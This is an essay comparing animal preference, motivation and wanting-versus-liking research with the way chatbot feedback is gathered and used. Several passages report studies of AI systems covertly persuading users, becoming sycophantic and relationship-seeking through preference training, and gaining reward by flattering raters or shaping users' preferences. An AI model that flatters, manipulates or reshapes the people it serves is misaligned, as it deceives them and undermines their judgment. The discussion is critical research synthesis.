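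Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times on MultiPref, a data set of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, and found that they did not help. To allow for fast and slow readers, they compared each worker's times only with that worker's other times. They suspect that the times were misleading because workers also had to rate and justify their choices. Simpler tasks might work better, but a rater can spot a spelling mistake at a glance and may need a minute to find a medical error, so judging by speed would wrongly suggest that the spelling matters more.

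### Graded ratings

Many developers ask people whether one answer is "slightly better" or "much better" than another, but these words are hard to turn into numbers. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Llama 2 project tried requiring larger score gaps for stronger preferences, with values such as 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four levels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) instead gave stronger preferences more weight in training, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the same method. Afsharrad and colleagues object that such numbers are arbitrary. Their method learns the boundaries between levels from the data, and predicts a rating to within one level about 85% of the time. It can predict the labels people use, but "much better" may still mean different things for a recipe and a diagnosis.

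Ratings seem to carry some information about how firm a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the cases they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance. Even if it is real, it shows that strong ratings are more repeatable, which is again a kind of consistency. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that giving strong preferences extra weight helps partly because raters make more mistakes when the difference is slight.

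It is less clear whether ratings improve training. Khorasani and colleagues combined them with an estimate of the noise on each request, and their best method beat standard DPO in 65–68% of comparisons on one data set. But a reward model judged those comparisons, and the method also adjusted for length, so the gain can't be attributed to ratings alone. In the MultiPref experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues found that using "slight" and "clear" ratings raised a reward model's benchmark score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised it by 3.0 points.

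Agreement may have worked best because the benchmark tests whether a reward model picks the right answer, and unanimous labels are more likely to be right. Agreement can't distinguish the spelling mistake from the medical error, since all four people would probably agree about both.

### The case for plain comparisons

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. If a chatbot writes ten answers to one question and the reward model picks the best, it makes no difference whether the winner leads by 1 point or 100. This argument is good for picking the best answer, but it doesn't cover training that has to sacrifice one kind of answer for another, the case Whitfill and Slocum's proof addresses.

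Comparisons are also easier to interpret across raters. A strict rater and a generous one may give the same answer 4 and 8 out of 10, yet both can prefer it to another. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report that most published studies favour comparisons over ratings of single items, and know of only one that argues the opposite. Raters use scales inconsistently and give many good items the top mark. Saving time is a weaker reason to ask only for comparisons, because rating one item can be quicker than reading two, and adding a price to a comparison took Whitfill and Slocum's labelers little extra time. Reliability is a better reason, because people in the three-day retest chose the same answer only 68% of the time overall, and a number adds another judgment that can vary.

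Developers can use both ratings and comparisons. In simulations with a fixed budget, Fageot and colleagues found that combining the two could work better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the system chose which of them to compare.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, and makes the score gap of the weaker one a margin for the stronger. A rater could say that correcting the medical advice matters more than correcting the spelling without putting a number on either. The answer wouldn't show how much more it matters, and the rater would have to consider four responses instead of two.

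## Preferences that depend on condition and past experience

A preference test measures one individual at one time, and the same test can give a different result when that individual is hungry, old, ill or used to something else. A labeler who would pay five dollars for a better answer today might pay only two next week. The heaviest door a mink will push to reach a pool can also change, so neither measurement gives a fixed value for the answer or the pool.

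Kirkden and Pajor (2006) point out in *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions* that researchers can also use these tests to find out whether an animal's wants change with its internal state or surroundings.

Animals' preferences often depend on their condition and past experience. Franks notes that researchers knew from the start that motivation varies with the time of day, the season and the animal's age. Experimenters can deal with these cycles by testing at different times, as with the sows that wanted straw just before farrowing. Wants that depend on how well the animal is already doing are harder to deal with. For example, an animal's interest in painkillers depends on whether it is in pain. New objects attract some animals and frighten others, often because of how well they are coping. Franks imagines researchers who drop a plastic cube into a tank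 of blue crabs and see the crabs avoid it. They could report that blue crabs dislike novelty or, more narrowly, that blue crabs in small, bare tanks dislike unnatural objects.

### Morphine and rat housing

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Bruce Alexander and colleagues began in Vancouver in the 1970s. Gage and Sumnall explain in *Rat Park* that the findings were less dramatic than the popular version, in which rats in bare cages took morphine while rats in rich social housing avoided it.

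The 1978 experiment started with 32 rats. Ten lived alone in cages measuring 18 by 25 cm and couldn't see their neighbours. The other 22 shared an enclosure of 8.8 square metres, later called Rat Park, with boxes, tubes and a climbing pole. For the first three weeks, all the rats had both water and a morphine solution, and both groups drank almost only water. The researchers then gave them only the morphine solution for 57 days, apart from four days when they could choose. The rats then went through eight three-day cycles of no fluid, then only morphine solution, then only water, again with four days of choice. The isolated rats drank more morphine than the Rat Park rats on these later choice days, and again in tests two and five weeks after the researchers withdrew the drug.

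So a bare cage alone didn't make rats want morphine. The difference appeared after weeks in which the rats had only morphine to drink. The colony rats kept drinking some morphine, so Franks goes too far in writing that richer housing turned the rats' motivation for opioids into an aversion.

The experiment had serious weaknesses. Only 27 rats survived to the end, and two of them were isolated females, the group that drank the most morphine. The researchers weighed the isolated rats' bottles but counted the drops that colony rats drank, so a leaky bottle could have been mistaken for a preference for morphine. Males and females lived together in the colony, and pregnancy may have changed what the females drank.

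In 1979, Alexander's group tested 36 rats with no previous exposure to morphine, and the isolated rats drank more than the colony rats only when the solution was very sweet. In 1981, the researchers raised rats either in isolation or in the colony, then moved half of each group to the other housing at 65 days old. Rats living in the colony after the move drank less morphine wherever they had grown up, which suggests that their current housing mattered more than their rearing.

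Other laboratories got mixed results. Hill and Powell reported in 1976 that rearing made no difference to morphine consumption, and that rats from richer housing drank more of a cocaine solution. Petrie repeated the 1979 experiment in 1996, using two recording methods to avoid the measurement problem. The colony rats drank about as much morphine as Alexander's had, but the isolated rats drank much less. Petrie suggested that the strain of rat had changed genetically in the meantime.

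*Have we reproduced Rat Park?* (Khoo, 2020) concludes that nobody has successfully replicated the original experiments directly, but that other studies reliably show that social contact and richer housing reduce opioid consumption. Some studies found no effect, and the results depend on the drug and on the rats' genes, age and sex. The general finding therefore still holds, but the original experiments are poor evidence of the size of the effect.

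### Losing interest in sugar

Poor conditions can also make an animal want good things less. Rodents eat sugar even when they are full, so researchers use a drop in sugar consumption as a sign of anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that is a main symptom of human depression.

Fureix, Beaulieu and colleagues, in *Investigating anhedonia in a non-conventional species*, tried this with 20 horses at a French riding school. Some spent long periods standing still with their necks stretched out and eyes open but unblinking. An observer checked each horse about 900 times over 15 days to measure how often it was withdrawn in this way. The researchers then fixed a block of flavoured sugar to the wall of each stall and weighed it over 30 hours, repeating the test with three flavours.

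The most withdrawn horses ate the least sugar (p = 0.04). After the researchers adjusted for appetite and wariness of new food, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The study is small and can't show what made the horses withdrawn, but it suggests the condition lasts, because the horses recorded as withdrawn five years earlier tended to still be withdrawn.

*Anhedonia in pigs?* (Figueroa, Solà-Oriol and colleagues, 2015) studied how stress affected young pigs' preference for dilute sugar water over plain water. Franks cites this work and the horse study as evidence that sugar doesn't motivate animals with poor welfare. But sugar consumption doesn't reliably indicate welfare, since *Social defeat-induced anhedonia* reports that stress has increased it, reduced it or left it unchanged, depending on the animals, the type of stress and the strength of the solution.

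Even so, the possibility is a problem for preference tests. Withdrawn horses might ignore treats, toys and company because their lives are already so poor. A researcher who saw this could easily conclude that horses don't value these things, and a stable could then use that conclusion to justify not providing them.

### Which wants to meet and which to treat

Franks asks how a caretaker can tell whether to provide what an animal wants or to change what it wants. In her experiments, some rats worked much harder than others to keep their surroundings dark, which is safer for a rat. These rats were also the least stressed. The test results fit two explanations of the other rats' behavior. They might have been healthy rats with less interest in safety, who should be left to live as they liked, or they might have been doing badly, with their lack of interest as a symptom.

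A caretaker can improve the animal's life and test it again, as researchers did when they moved rats into the colony in the 1981 morphine experiment. If a want fades, it may have been a response to the old conditions. But the new conditions shape wants too, and Franks suspects that no animal has a "normal" level of motivation to compare with. The caretaker still needs some independent idea of what a healthy animal is like.

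Franks imagines a pig that people have engineered to want a gestation stall, a crate in which a pregnant sow can't turn around. Farmers have already changed what animals want by breeding them for thousands of years to be docile, which means not wanting to run from people or escape.

Suppose this sow chooses the stall over a field and pushes a heavy door to get back into it. Her choices would be sincere, and forcing her to live in the field might make her miserable, but her muscles could still waste away in the stall. Her preference can help a farmer decide whether to let her have the stall, but using it to justify breeding more pigs like her would be circular, because the breeder would be creating the preference that justifies the stall.

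Philosophers call a related problem in people "adaptive preferences". In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has stopped wanting the grapes because it can't have them, so Elster argued that its indifference is no reason to give them to someone else. Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want little, so a government that looks only at how satisfied they are will underestimate what they lack. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widows reported much less ill health than widowers, although there was little reason to think they were healthier. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in India who did not regard their condition as unhealthy until they learned more about it. She proposed judging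 people's situations by a list of things everyone should have the opportunity to do and be, such as living in good health.

The bred sow is a harder case than the fox. Elster could object to how the fox's preference changed, but the sow has had the same preference all her life.

We have good reasons to hesitate before overriding what people say they want. Everyone adjusts to what is possible, and a person who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and comes to enjoy teaching doesn't need treatment. A choice that seems to reflect a distorted preference may also be a sensible one among bad options. A woman who stays with a cruel husband may want to leave but have nowhere to go. And anyone who dislikes an answer can dismiss it as adaptation. People who have never lived with a disability often do this when disabled people say that their lives are good.

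For these reasons, suspecting that a preference is adaptive is a better argument for offering people more options and information than for deciding for them. Nussbaum's list fits this approach because people are free to turn down the opportunities it lists. Unlike the sow, people can also explain how they came to want something and say whether they are glad they want it.

### Feedback from people in different states

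A comparison between two chatbot responses doesn't show what state the rater was in. The same person might choose the warmer response when lonely, choose the shorter one when busy, and skim both when tired. It isn't clear how much loneliness or tiredness changes feedback in practice, but there is evidence about two other conditions: being new to a chatbot and not having wanted one.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found a small change of the same kind. Over about four weeks, users' average rating of their experience with a chatbot rose from 3.75 to 3.90 out of 5, and their trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42. A developer who released an update during those weeks could mistake the effect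 of users' growing familiarity for an improvement in the chatbot.

Pairwise comparison helps with this, as it does with strict and generous raters, but it doesn't help when experience changes which response the person prefers. A beginner may want every step of a spreadsheet formula explained, and a month later want only the formula.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ratings also depend on what people wanted beforehand. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat. Among those who talked with the AI, people who had preferred it reported more empathy and satisfaction than people who had preferred a human. The researchers also used a language model to score the conversations and found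 no difference between the two groups in how empathetic the AI's messages were. Most feedback on chatbots comes from people who chose to use one, so it may overstate how well the same responses would suit everyone else.

### How AI use changes opinions and tastes

The system that collects the feedback can also change what people want. After their chats, 70.1% of the participants who had talked with an AI said they would choose an AI for such a conversation in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. Based on the numbers in each group, about 68% of the first group and about 62% of the second had wanted an AI to begin with. Most of the gap therefore came from people who talked with a stranger and became more willing to do so again, so the human conversations apparently changed preferences more than the AI ones did.

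Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, a human or both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
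|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Over the same period, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% across all groups. Because assignment was random, the results are good evidence that the topic of conversation mattered. However, some of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out, and those who stayed may have been easier to win over. The study also recorded whom people said they would turn to, rather than whom they did turn to.

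These changes could feed back into training. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the preferences of 1,500 people, then asked 530 of them to talk with the models two years later. People preferred these models to a generic one, but the training had made the models more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. In the 28-day study, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to favour AI afterwards. So a chatbot might learn from ratings to behave in ways that make people want more of it. Neither study tested this whole process, and the link between validation and favouring AI is only a correlation. People who were already warming to the chatbot may have confided in it more, which would have prompted more validation.

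More research exists on opinions, and it shows that discussing a subject with an AI can change people's opinions about it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of the people who talked with a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked with a balanced chatbot. The disagreement therefore accounts for only part of the 59%. The study had just 83 participants. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that voice conversations with an AI shifted opinions even when the AI wasn't instructed to persuade.

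But most conversations aren't about politics. Velez and colleagues recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot as they would any other. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that these effects would change the vote on a basic income proposal by 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

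The secret arguments had little effect partly because many people never encountered them. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of the group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, but 40% had still not encountered the subject by the end. This is reassuring about covert political persuasion, but less so about people's taste for chatbots themselves, because every conversation gives them experience of talking with one.

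### Whose preferences should count

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) observes that people's goals change over months of using AI, but most ways of training and testing language models assume that preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what goes wrong when an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In the usual mathematical model, a reward function gives each action a score. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

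In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently hates the idea and scores it at −100. But one exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each further exposure at +100. Suppose that the system makes three decisions and that doing nothing scores zero. The total for showing him conspiracy theories every time depends on which Bob does the scoring:

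| Whose preferences count | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier: Bob at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Current: Bob at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
| Later: Bob at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that time, it accepts one bad score to make him easier to please later. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks come close to this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. If only Bob's later preferences count, his original objection doesn't matter. They compare this second approach to standard RLHF, in which people judge a response after reading it, so a response can score well by flattering or misleading them.

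Relying on Bob's earlier preferences works here, but it would fail if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist. The system would then keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he lost interest. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might encourage the unhealthy thinking that brought the client to therapy. Retraining on newer preferences may not help, because by then the client may ask for that encouragement.

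Relying on earlier preferences doesn't even stop the system from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who longs to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates and keeps him there.

Making the system less far-sighted helps in some cases. A system that counts Bob's current preferences and makes only one decision would leave him alone, because it would never collect the later rewards. But short-sighted systems have other faults, such as favouring clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later.

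Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious objectives allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. For Bob, this leaves doing nothing as the only option. It could also rule out much of what a tutor or therapist does, because their work involves changing people.

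These deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the system knows exactly what each version of the person wants, so more feedback wouldn't solve the problem. The scores alone also don't determine what the system should do, because the same scores fit very different situations. Bob could be a boy who hates piano lessons but would come to love them, and many people would then want the system to go ahead. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that aim only to satisfy the preferences people express. By that standard, a system that respects what people want looks the same as one that has shaped them to want what it provides, much as the sow's choices would make the stall look like a good home.

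## The difference between wanting and liking

An animal that works hard for something doesn't necessarily enjoy it. Wanting is the pull to seek or continue an experience, while liking is the pleasure the experience gives. The two usually go together, which is why an animal pushing hard on a heavy door to reach something looks like evidence that it benefits a lot. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the scientists who separated wanting from liking had assumed until the late 1980s that one implied the other. They changed their minds after experiments in which rats seemed to enjoy sugar but would do nothing to get it.

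### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, the University of Michigan psychologists who led this work, explain in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998) why the usual tests can't separate wanting from liking. Researchers record what an animal chooses, how much it eats or how hard it works, and infer that it likes the reward. But all of these measures would also go up if the animal came to want the reward more without liking it more.

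To measure liking separately from wanting, researchers need a response that doesn't depend on the animal seeking anything. Babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, and apes and monkeys make similar ones. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. An experimenter can run a liquid straight into a rat's mouth through a fine tube, so that the rat doesn't have to approach, choose or work for it, then film the rat's face and count these reactions in slow motion. Researchers have used these reactions to measure liking, and approach, effort and voluntary eating to measure wanting.

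Berridge and Robinson used both measures to study dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Most neuroscientists then believed that dopamine produced pleasure. If so, rats without it should stop enjoying sugar. In the first study, a toxin destroyed about 85% of the rats' dopamine on average. The rats stopped eating and drinking, but their faces still showed normal reactions to tastes. However, the remaining dopamine might have been enough for pleasure, or the damage might have reduced the facial reactions to reflexes, cut off from the parts of the brain that judge whether a taste is good.

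The 1998 experiments answered both. This time the toxin destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions. Rats with such damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve even when food is within reach unless someone feeds them. The rats in the experiments still reacted normally to sugar and quinine. When the researchers trained them to associate a sweet taste with sickness, they began to gape at it, which they wouldn't have done if their reactions were a fixed reflex. A drug that makes food more palatable also increased their positive reactions to sweetness.

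In a later experiment, Berridge and other colleagues raised dopamine instead. They bred mice with a mutation that left about 70% more dopamine than usual between their brain cells, and trained these mice and ordinary ones to run down an alley for a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. During training, the mutants reached the cereal sooner. They didn't run faster, but they paused about once per trial, compared with 15 times for the ordinary mice, and turned back much less often. But when the mice drank sugar water at three strengths, the mutants' faces showed no more liking than the ordinary mice's, and at the highest strength they showed less. The measure could detect differences in liking, since the sweetest drink produced more positive reactions than the weakest.

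The mouse result is harder to interpret than the rat result. The ordinary mice caught up by the end of training, so the mutants may have learned the task faster rather than wanted the cereal more. A mutation present from birth can also change many other things in the brain.

### A sudden taste for salt

These experiments leave open a simpler account of wanting, in which animals want whatever has given them pleasure before. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested this with salt in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever slid into the cage with a particular sound, they would get a squirt of salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, straight into the mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. The salt made the rats gape, and they soon learned to turn away from its lever,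 with some pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a shortage of sodium, a state none of them had ever been in. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs hadn't just made all levers more attractive.

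These rats had no pleasant memories of strong salt, so past pleasure can't explain why they wanted it. But the experiment doesn't show wanting without any liking, because over 80% of the rats also made positive faces at the lever itself, and they liked the salt when the researchers later gave it to them. Their wanting was therefore consistent with their later liking, even though it contradicted their memories of the salt.

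The result also depends on the type of test. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which salt-hungry rats didn't perform an action that would bring them salt until they had tasted salt while hungry for it. A rat that relies on its memory of what an action brought may therefore show no interest in salt, while a rat that sees a cue for salt goes straight to it. Something similar may have happened with the mink whose motivation for toys fell when they couldn't sense the toys from where they made their choice.

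### Incentive salience and addiction

Berridge and Robinson call this pull "incentive salience". A cue that has it grabs the animal's attention and draws the animal towards it. The strength of the pull depends on what the animal has learned about the cue and on the state of its brain when it meets the cue. If we leave out rewards expected later, the model in the salt paper is

pull of the cue = r + log κ

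where r is the value the animal has learned and κ (kappa) is how strongly its current state amplifies the cue. If the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the pull equals the learned value. Suppose r is −2 for the salt lever and a shortage of sodium raises κ to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the pull becomes +1 and the rat approaches, without having learned anything new. The formula describes the reversal, but it doesn't say in advance how large κ will be, or why it should rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever.

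Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the best-known use of the idea in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated bouts of drug use make some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to drugs and to reminders of them, and that this change can last for years. Since dopamine drives wanting, these people come to want the drug more even if the pleasure stays the same or fades. Many twentieth-century theories held instead that people take drugs first for pleasure and later to avoid withdrawal, which doesn't explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, or why they become addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. The 1993 theory covers only compulsive addiction, which most users never develop. For example, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

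Some of the evidence comes from people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they had become apathetic about such rewards. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. People may not notice what they are drawn to, so asking them won't always reveal it.

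Other researchers explain addiction mainly by distress, habit or weakened self-control. Robinson and Berridge accept that distress and poor self-control contribute. But they argue that many people relapse when they aren't distressed, and that someone who has to find money and a dealer every day is solving new problems rather than following a habit. Some theories also still rely on the older view of dopamine and attribute addiction to a reduced capacity for pleasure.

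### What a weighted door measures

Demand tests measure wanting, which can be very different from liking. In an extreme case described by Berridge and Robinson, rats ate avidly whenever an electrode stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Their faces showed no more pleasure than usual, and if anything more disgust. If someone had run a demand test while the current was on, the rats would probably have worked hard for the food, and the researcher could have concluded that the food was doing them a lot of good.

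This is less of a problem for the mink experiments than it may seem, because these splits between wanting and liking came from toxins, electrodes, drugs and mutations. Natural hunger increases both. A healthy mink that pushes a 2 kg door to reach water probably does enjoy the water, although the pushing doesn't prove it. There is more doubt about animals in poor conditions. Robinson and Berridge report that stress can make reminders of a reward more powerful, so a stressed animal might push harder for a pool without enjoying it any more. A farmer still couldn't ignore the pushing, since being unable to get something can be frustrating even if having it would give little pleasure.

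Some welfare scientists have taken up the distinction. Gygax (2017), in *Wanting, liking and welfare*, connects it to how feelings help control vertebrate behaviour. The distinction also affects the conditioned place preference test that Franks recommends. That test requires less of the animal than a weighted door, but it still measures where the animal goes. In earlier work that Robinson and Berridge cite, rats short of sodium immediately returned to a place where they had previously been given salt. An animal's attraction to a place therefore depends on its current state as well as on how pleasant its experience there was.

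Measures of pleasure are less developed. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* reports that researchers often score the faces of rats and mice for pain but rarely for other feelings. In one exception, rats' ears changed colour and angle after a person played with them. Rats also call at around 50 kHz, too high for people to hear, when they play, but researchers haven't found calls in mice that clearly separate good states from bad ones. Berridge and Robinson's method works only for things that an experimenter can put in an animal's mouth, so it can't measure how much an animal likes a pool or a companion.

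### Do the faces show felt pleasure?

The strongest reason for doubt is that the faces don't require a whole brain. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that sweet tastes produce these faces in rats whose forebrain has been disconnected, and in babies born without most of theirs. If so, an animal might make the face without feeling anything. Berridge and Robinson can reply that learning changed the faces their rats made, and that such changes disappear when the forebrain is disconnected, so in an intact rat the face reflects the brain's evaluation of the taste. But this doesn't show that the rat consciously feels pleasure, and Berridge and Robinson argue that reward doesn't have to be conscious.

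Licking, another measure, suggests that dopamine does affect liking. Rats lick a sweet drink in bursts, which get shorter when the drink is less sweet. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that drugs that block dopamine also shorten the bursts, as if the rats enjoyed the drink less. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* argues that licking reflects wanting as well as liking, because a rat has to approach a drink before it can lick it. This objection is reasonable, but it assumes that facial reactions are a purer measure of liking, which is the point in dispute.

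The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls doubts that wanting and liking need separate explanations. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out his theory that genes or learning make something a goal, and that this explains both why an animal works for it and why the animal feels something on getting it. On this view, incentive salience describes a narrower habit of approaching things that have come to signal a reward. If Rolls is right, an animal that deliberately works for something it knows well gives better evidence of liking than one that rushes towards a cue.

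### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Many signals that developers collect from chatbot users, such as whether they keep chatting or return the next day, are also closer to wanting than to liking, while a rating given straight after a conversation is closer to liking. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked wanting and liking for a month to see whether they would diverge.

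The researchers used Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 70B model and trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that changes the model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Adding this vector made the model joke, confide in the user and claim to have feelings. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers created five versions of the model by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it. Written instructions would have been simpler, but participants could have overridden them by asking the chatbot to act differently. In tests, such requests barely affected the steered model.

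The researchers enrolled 2,028 adults chosen to resemble the UK population, and about 90% of them finished. Participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which version each participant used, whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100. Each week, they also rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

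In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest from people coming to like the cold ones more. A developer who tested only first impressions would have correctly picked the warm versions but overestimated their lead at session twenty almost threefold. The warm versions led only in appeal, since people found both kinds about equally helpful.

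The moderately warm version, at 0.5, was the most appealing, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers also scored 100 other models on the same scale, and the typical 2025 model scored about 0.3, fairly close to the most appealing level.

People stayed attached to the chatbot even as its appeal faded. Those with warm versions were about 6 points sadder at the end of each week than those with cold ones. Sadness rose over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Yet people felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this feeling also declined faster with warmer versions.

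By the end, people with warm versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Discussing personal matters rather than policy raised this intention by 7.5 points, which fits the shift towards AI in the 28-day ChatGPT study. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, neither warmth nor topic had a clear effect on this intention a month later.

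The warm versions didn't measurably improve wellbeing. They lifted people's mood just after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month, and questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact showed no clear difference. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The policy conversations may have helped, rather than the personal ones doing harm. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group improved and the personal group stayed about the same, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies.

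Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each person's liking and wanting changed over the month. They measured liking by likeability and engagement, and wanting by sadness at the end of the week.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less include users of all five versions, even the coldest. Using a warm version instead of a cold one raised the share of people who showed this pattern by about 4 percentage points. The share was about 9 points higher among people who discussed personal matters with a warm version than among people who discussed policy with a cold one. So most of those who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one as well.

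The table also shows only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking slipped by one point is in the same cell as someone who became thoroughly bored. Wanting was measured with a single statement about sadness, and sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Being sad to see something end is different from being drawn back to it. The researchers couldn't use return visits to measure wanting because they were paying people to come back.

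They did include one test of behaviour. At the end, people could finish immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44% said goodbye, and they were much sadder that the conversations were over than those who didn't. But on average, people with warm versions were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also did. People who had talked with the chatbot for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked with it once, but this comparison wasn't randomised either.

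The trial is good evidence that first impressions exaggerate the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot, and that attachment can grow while appeal fades. It is weaker evidence of anything like addiction, because the effects were modest, most people's liking and wanting moved in the same direction, and nobody measured dopamine or tested whether reminders of the chatbot drew people back. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the more likely harm is losing time that people could have spent on something better for them.

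### When engagement rises and value falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that even a company that cares only about its users' happiness can have this problem if it can see only what they do. In their model, a user has an impulsive side, which takes the next item whenever it is tempting, and a reflective side, which considers whether the item is worth the time.

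A simplified version shows how this misleads the company. Suppose someone opens an app to read a message from a friend, which is worth 10 points to them. Each post they read after that takes away 1 point, because they would rather be doing something else. After each item, there is a probability p that they read another post on impulse. Otherwise, they reflect and close the app. On average, they read p/(1 − p) extra posts.

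| Chance of being carried on | Items read per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| 95% | 20 | 10 − 19 = −9 |

As the posts become more tempting, the company sees its users read two items per visit, then five, then ten. It could easily conclude that the app is improving, even though a visit has lost almost all its value. At 95%, users who can foresee how the visit will go stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in their fuller model, too, engagement can climb steadily until people suddenly quit.

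Engagement can also rise for good reasons. Suppose each extra post were worth a net 1 point to the user, who deliberately read nine of them. The company would again see ten items per visit, but the visit would now be worth 19 points instead of 1. Whether more engagement is good for users depends on what the company changed to get it. A chatbot developer who counts messages has the same problem, since a longer conversation could mean that the chatbot was useful or that it was hard to leave.

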